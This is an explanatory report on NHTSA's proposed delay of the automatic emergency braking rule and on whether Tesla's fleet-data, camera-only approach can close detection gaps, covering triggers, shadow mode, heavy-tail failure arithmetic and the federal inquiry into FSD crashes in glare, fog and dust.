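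Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety criticized the proposal the same day in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the group calling it "an unnecessary delay". The group found the decision especially confusing because the Department of Transportation is also trying to speed up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which depend on automatic braking.

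That comparison only partly supports the group's case. Driverless taxis do brake for stopped vehicles, but many carry lidar and far more computing power than an ordinary car. Their performance suggests that better equipment can solve much of the problem, though it isn't evidence that carmakers can do so for $24 per vehicle.

NHTSA's figures allow a rough estimate of the harm from the delay. Only new cars have to meet the standard, so the benefit grows as they replace older ones. Once the whole fleet complies, the standard would save 362 lives a year, roughly as many as one year's new cars would save over their lifetimes. Exempting two years' worth of cars would therefore lead to about 724 more deaths and 49,000 more injuries over the decades those cars stay on the road. The harm would be smaller if many of the cars met the standard anyway or came close to it.

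NHTSA is also asking for data on whether the requirements are practicable, how often cars brake falsely and how dangerous unexpected braking is. The agency considered these questions settled enough in 2024 to issue the standard, so the answers could lead it to relax the tests as well as the deadline. If carmakers submit counts of false braking per mile, the public may finally learn how large the trade-off is.

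The comment period lasts 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, so it will close in late January 2027 at the earliest. The court case is still pending. Until NHTSA issues a final rule, the legal deadline for major carmakers remains 1 September 2029.

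## Can data from millions of cars close the gaps? (2019 to 2026)

A carmaker can't easily add radar to a car it has already sold, but it can update the software. If the car fails to brake for overturned trucks because its software was trained on too few examples, the company could find more in recordings from customers' cars, retrain the software and send the update to the whole fleet. Tesla has relied on this approach more than any other carmaker, and since 2021 without radar.

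### From a customer's drive to a software update

Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, explained the method to investors in April 2019. Customers' cars record far more video than they can upload, so engineers send them triggers, small programs that save a short clip when a chosen condition occurs. One of his examples was a bicycle on a rack behind a car. The object detector identified the car and bicycle as separate objects, which could cause planning errors. Tesla collected similar images from its fleet, labellers marked the car and bicycle as one object, and engineers then retrained the network.

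Some clips need no human labeller. To teach the software to recognise when a car in the next lane is about to cut in, Tesla collected clips of cars cutting in. The end of each clip shows the car changing lanes, so software can label the earlier images.

Before a release, Tesla runs a new network in "shadow mode", in which the network makes predictions but doesn't control the car. If the network would have braked but the driver kept going, or the other way round, one of them was probably wrong, and the car can save the clip. Engineers then add these clips to the training data, retrain the network and repeat the process.

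At a research conference in June 2021, Karpathy said his team had written 221 triggers to collect training data for the network that was to replace radar. The triggers fired when, for example, camera and radar disagreed, a detection flickered, one forward camera detected an object and another did not, or the driver braked hard. Seven rounds of shadow mode produced a million clips of about ten seconds each, with six billion labels giving objects' distance and speed. These figures are Tesla's own and show how much work went into the network, not how accurate it was.

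### Driving without radar

Tesla announced in May 2021 that it was dropping the forward radar from the Model 3 and Model Y, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's summary of an Electrek report. From then on, a trained network had to estimate distance and speed.

Elon Musk argued at the time that when radar and camera disagree, the software has to choose which to rely on, and that the camera is more precise. Karpathy showed a case in which the old system mistook a bridge for a stopped vehicle and slowed down. In another, the radar kept losing track of a car ahead that was braking hard.

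Whether removing the radar made missed detections more common depends on how the software had used it. Suppose a camera misses 10 percent of stopped vehicles in clear weather and 80 percent in fog, while a radar system misses 20 percent in both because its software confuses them with clutter. If their errors are independent, the shares of stopped vehicles missed are:

| Rule for braking | Clear weather | Fog |
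|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar must agree | 28% | 84% |
| Camera alone | 10% | 80% |
| Either is enough | 2% | 16% |

Tesla's emergency braking followed the first rule in the Delray Beach and Culver City crashes. A camera alone misses fewer stopped vehicles than that rule in clear weather and does no worse in fog. But without radar, Tesla can't use the third rule, which requires a radar good enough that the car doesn't brake for every bridge.

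The loss is greater for moving vehicles, which radar can track in fog without any help from a camera.

Ifeng also reports, second-hand, that Tesla engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. According to the same account, he later conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar and cameras together would be better than cameras alone, but said that no radar was good enough.

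In an interview summarized in Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk* (2026), Sterling Anderson, who once ran the Autopilot programme, called the camera-only approach almost dogmatic and pointed out that radar measures relative speed directly. Anderson now has a commercial interest in the question, because he is chief product officer at General Motors, which is preparing a system with cameras, radar and lidar for 2028.

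### What a large fleet can collect

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) quotes a post in which Tesla makes the case for fleet data. Tesla wrote that a person might drive half a million miles in 50 years, and that its cars together cover that distance every 3.5 minutes. It said FSD can therefore "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare".

The first half of this claim is plausible. At that rate the fleet covers about 206 million miles a day, or 75 billion a year. If a driver comes upon an overturned truck in the lane once in 500 million miles, which is a thousand driving lifetimes, Tesla's cars would come upon about 150 a year, compared with 60 images in the RoadAnomaly benchmark.

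The second half depends on networks improving as their training data grow, and there is good evidence that they do in one part of driving. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes models of many sizes trained at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company. The models predict where up to eight road users, including the car itself, will go over the next 11 seconds. The dataset contained 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving, all done manually by Waymo's safety drivers.

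Prediction error fell as a power law of the computing used for training, so each tenfold increase in computing reduced it by the same proportion. Simulated driving also improved. Better prediction does not guarantee this, because a model can predict recorded traffic well and still drive badly when its own errors add up.

To use extra computing efficiently, a developer should enlarge the model faster than the dataset (its growth exponent is 1.5 times as large). With ten times the computing, the best model has about 4.3 times as many parameters and trains on about 2.6 times as many examples. For a given amount of computing, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model. The Waymo team suspects this is partly because a driving model needs more data to learn the less common situations.

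These results support Tesla's approach to planning more than its approach to detection. Waymo's models start with the position, speed and outline of each road user that other software has detected in the sensor data. If that software misses a stopped van, the van is absent from the input, and even a larger model will plan a path through it. The dataset also includes some freeway driving, but its average speed is only about 12.5 mph, so most of it must be city traffic.

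Research on end-to-end models, which take camera images as input, is more relevant to the question. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined larger versions of these models with additional cameras. The 2026 paper also cites a 2024 finding that adding rare scenarios to the training data helps more than adding scenarios at random, which supports the use of triggers. Tesla's cars cover the distance in Waymo's dataset in about 40 minutes, but the finding also suggests that the number of miles driven is a poor measure of how useful a fleet's data are.

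Adding data can reduce errors slowly even when the improvement follows a reliable power law. If each tenfold increase in data halves the number of missed detections, reducing them by a factor of 16 takes 10,000 times as much data.

### The heavy tail

Phil Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer quoted earlier on false alarms, published the best-known objection in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). He argued that if failures come from the long tail, a company can't make a car safe just by driving, waiting for failures and fixing each one.

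If there were 100,000 kinds of event that each occurred once in 10 billion miles, together they would occur once every 100,000 miles. Over a billion miles, the cars would meet a given kind 0.1 times on average, so the probability of meeting it at least once would be 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 percent. Even if engineers fixed every kind the cars had met, the remaining 90.5 percent would together still occur about once every 110,000 miles.

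For comparison, ten kinds of event that each occur once in a million miles also add up to one event every 100,000 miles. A fleet would encounter all ten within a few million miles, and then there would be no new kinds left to find. Early in testing, the two situations look the same.

Here is how the 100,000 kinds work out over longer distances:

| Miles recorded | Kinds met at least once | Miles between events of a kind not yet met |
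|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9.5% | 110,000 |
| 10 billion | 63% | 270,000 |
| 50 billion | 99.3% | 15 million |
| 75 billion | 99.94% | 180 million |

The table assumes that the cars record every event and that a single example is enough to fix the problem. Under those assumptions, Tesla's fleet would reach the last row in a year, and its size seems to answer Koopman. If triggers catch only one event in ten, however, a year of driving captures 53 percent of the kinds, and if they catch one in a hundred, it captures 7 percent. If the network needs 100 examples of each kind, collecting them takes about 13 years even if the triggers catch every event.

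Real events also vary in frequency, and some will be much rarer than once in 10 billion miles. Roads and vehicles change while the cars are collecting data.

Networks can generalize, which favours Tesla's position. A network that has learned to avoid sofas and mattresses will probably avoid an armchair, so the three may count as one kind of object. The number of kinds depends on which objects the network treats as alike, and nobody can count them in advance. The two sides disagree mainly about how well networks generalize. If networks generalize well, the tail is much shorter than a list of objects suggests, and a large fleet can cover most of it.

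Koopman concluded that cars must also detect when they encounter something unfamiliar, so that they can slow down or warn the driver.

### Hazards that start no upload

A trigger needs a signal inside the car, and an object that the network never detects may not produce one. The possibilities for an overturned truck are:

| What happens | Signal that could start an upload |
|---|---|
| The network detects the truck in some images and loses it in others | Flickering detection |
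| One forward camera detects it and another does not | Disagreement between cameras |
| No detection, the driver brakes hard | Hard braking |
| No detection, the driver changes lanes in good time | None, since it looks like any other lane change |
| No detection, the truck is in the next lane | None |
| No detection, nobody reacts | The crash |

In the fourth and fifth rows, the car records exactly what Tesla needs and then discards it. The case in the fourth row is more likely when an attentive driver looks well ahead, because that driver rarely has to brake hard.

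False alarms are easier to collect than missed detections. When the network detects an obstacle that isn't there and the driver carries on, the mismatch can trigger an upload. A company that retrains on whatever data its triggers collect could therefore reduce phantom braking faster than missed detections, and could even make missed detections more common without noticing.

Radar used to provide an independent check on the camera. A strong radar echo with no matching object in the image could mean that the camera had missed something. A mismatch between radar and camera was one of Karpathy's 221 triggers, but cars without radar can't use it.

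Random uploads are no substitute. If Tesla saved one ten-second clip every 100,000 miles, it would collect 750,000 clips a year, but each clip would cover only about 300 metres at motorway speed. Such a sample would include one of the 150 overturned trucks about once every several thousand years.

Engineers can avoid part of the problem once they have an example. After the Taiwan crash, Tesla could have collected images resembling the truck's roof from its cars, as it did with the bicycles. The method works well for gaps that somebody has already noticed, often because of a crash.

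### From uploaded clips to a better network

Suppose Tesla has a training set of 100 million images and only 100 of them show overturned trucks, a disparity engineers call class imbalance. Training reduces the network's total error. If the average error is 0.01 for an ordinary image and 5 for an overturned truck, the trucks contribute 500 to a total of about a million. Cutting the error on ordinary images by 0.05 percent would reduce the total as much as eliminating the error on the trucks.

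Engineers can raise overturned trucks' share of the total error to a third by showing the network each truck image 1,000 times. But there are still only 100 different images, and the network may memorize them. It also learns from a set in which overturned trucks are 1,000 times as common as on the road, so it will report them too readily unless engineers raise the detection threshold.

Labelling errors do the most damage in rare classes. If a set of 100 million images has 100 correctly labelled overturned trucks, and labellers wrongly mark one in every million of the other images as containing one, about half of the "overturned truck" labels will be wrong. The same error rate would make no noticeable difference for cars and lane markings, which appear in far more images.

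Retraining can also undo earlier progress. A network stores everything it has learned in the same set of numbers, so adjusting them to recognize debris can make it worse at recognizing motorcycles. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Engineers usually counter it by keeping old examples in the training data and testing each new version on them, but small losses are hard to measure. If detection of one kind of object falls from 95 to 90 percent, a test with 20 clips would typically show 18 successes instead of 19. To detect that drop reliably, engineers would need roughly 430 clips of that kind for each version.

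In software engineering, a regression is the loss of something that used to work. NHTSA noticed that Tesla "frequently" uses the term as a metric in its internal documents, which suggests that Tesla tracks the problem. The agency has asked the company to define the term and provide comparisons between versions.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

The federal inquiry into FSD in poor visibility is the most direct public test of Tesla's approach. NHTSA opened it on 17 October 2024 after four crashes. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian in one crash and that the other three involved Model 3s. On 18 March 2026, in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency had counted nine crashes, with one death and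 one injury, and had six more incidents left to analyze.

The alleged defect is in a function Tesla calls degradation detection, which is supposed to recognize when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it did not detect such conditions, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD lost track of, or never detected, a vehicle ahead in its path.

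NHTSA hasn't published whether those vehicles were moving or stopped. If they were moving, even an ordinary cruise-control radar would probably have tracked them. If they were stopped, radar might have helped, but only if the software had acted on its readings without confirmation from the camera.

The cars covered go back to model year 2016, when Tesla still fitted radar, but NHTSA describes FSD in all of them as relying only on cameras.

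Tesla began developing an update to degradation detection on 28 June 2024, seven months after the pedestrian died on 28 November 2023 and one day after it reported the crash to NHTSA. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time.

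Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA thinks this may have led to under-reporting. The method depends on finding failures, and crashes should be the easiest failures to find, although the labels in question describe crashes rather than objects in training images.

Nine crashes are very few for 3.2 million cars, and this record, like the other federal ones, doesn't include the miles driven. NHTSA has asked for total mileage by driving mode, which would help, but it has not asked for mileage in fog.

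### Data, sensors or thresholds

Glare, fog and dust are not rare events. NHTSA calls them "relatively common", and a fleet that covers 206 million miles a day must drive into low sun every morning. It is therefore unlikely that these crashes happened because Tesla had too few recordings of glare. A stopped van in front of a low sun is rarer and may well be missing from the training data, but two other causes could produce the same crash. NHTSA's letter of July 2026 asks about all three:

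| Possible cause | What NHTSA asked Tesla for | Would more recordings help? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in training data | Number of training examples with fog, glare and airborne dust | Yes, with correct labels |
| Limit of the sensor | Greatest detection distance in fog, smoke and glare | Only until the network uses all the information in the image |
| Choice of threshold | Cut-off values and counts of false alarms and missed detections | Partly, by separating the two better |

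The sensor limit is easiest to calculate for fog. The contrast between an object and its background shrinks with distance d roughly as e^(−3d/V), where the visibility V is the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains. If visibility is 100 metres, a van 50 metres away keeps 22 percent of its contrast. At 150 metres it keeps 1.1 percent, or about 3 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, a difference that sensor noise can easily hide.

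More training can teach a network to recognize fainter vans up to a point, beyond which the only safe response is to drive more slowly. A car that detects a van at 100 metres and brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, can stop in time only if it is travelling at 88 km/h or less. If it detects the van at 50 metres, the limit is 62 km/h. To follow such a rule, the car has to estimate how far away it can detect objects, so detecting when its view is degraded is more important than detecting any single class of object.

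Glare can be worse, because it drives the affected pixels to their maximum value. A van and the sky behind it then look identical in those pixels, and training can't separate them. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that it had solved this with "direct photon-counting". The term apparently means giving the network the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. That helps if the processing had removed useful detail, but it can't restore detail the sensor never recorded.

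Darkness limits cameras in a similar way, but not lidar or radar. In October 2026, Musk said that small, dark animals on grey asphalt were particularly difficult at night, according to Yeniçağ's *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* goes too far in calling the camera-only system "essentially blind" in glare, fog or dust, because the crashes under investigation don't show that it usually fails in those conditions.

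Tesla could change its thresholds without collecting more data, but it would have to trade false alarms against missed detections. NHTSA asks which FSD updates since April 2023 reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether they increased missed detections. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A less noticeable alert helps the driver less, even if the network detects poor visibility perfectly.

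The document that has attracted the most attention is "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla gave the agency. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) connects it to the removal of radar, and NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Its content isn't public. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical scenario, so the title doesn't prove that Tesla regretted removing radar.

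NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those about the radar document, regressions and false braking. Tesla's answer on the number of fog, glare and dust examples was still due on 12 August. The public may not learn much from the replies. Land Line reported that when NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, nearly all of the 55 documents on its page were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

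### Emergency scenes and version 15

Parked emergency vehicles are a better test of fleet learning than fog, because a camera can usually detect them and Tesla has known about the problem since 2018. Tesla tried to close this gap with a 2021 update for flashing lights. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closure marked with cones, flares and emergency lights on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

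Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on at impact, and the software version is unknown. If the car's data confirm that FSD was on, five years of data collection had not made the system reliable in the type of scene Tesla had most reason to collect.

Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to a small group of customers on 21 November 2026 and says it detects debris and small animals better. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the part of the network that processes images also learned from millions of internet videos, which improved "the critical intervention rate by 25x". Tesla already had the largest fleet to collect data from, but it says it added these videos to help the network generalize better and use data more efficiently.

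Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* notes that Tesla hasn't explained how it calculated the factor of 25. Nobody outside the company can check the figure without the number of miles, the definition of "critical" and the version used for comparison. An intervention rate also depends on whether drivers notice hazards, and the same software release makes attention monitoring less strict in the faster driving profiles. If drivers watch the road less as a result, they will intervene less often, and Tesla will receive fewer clips of the hazards its network missed.
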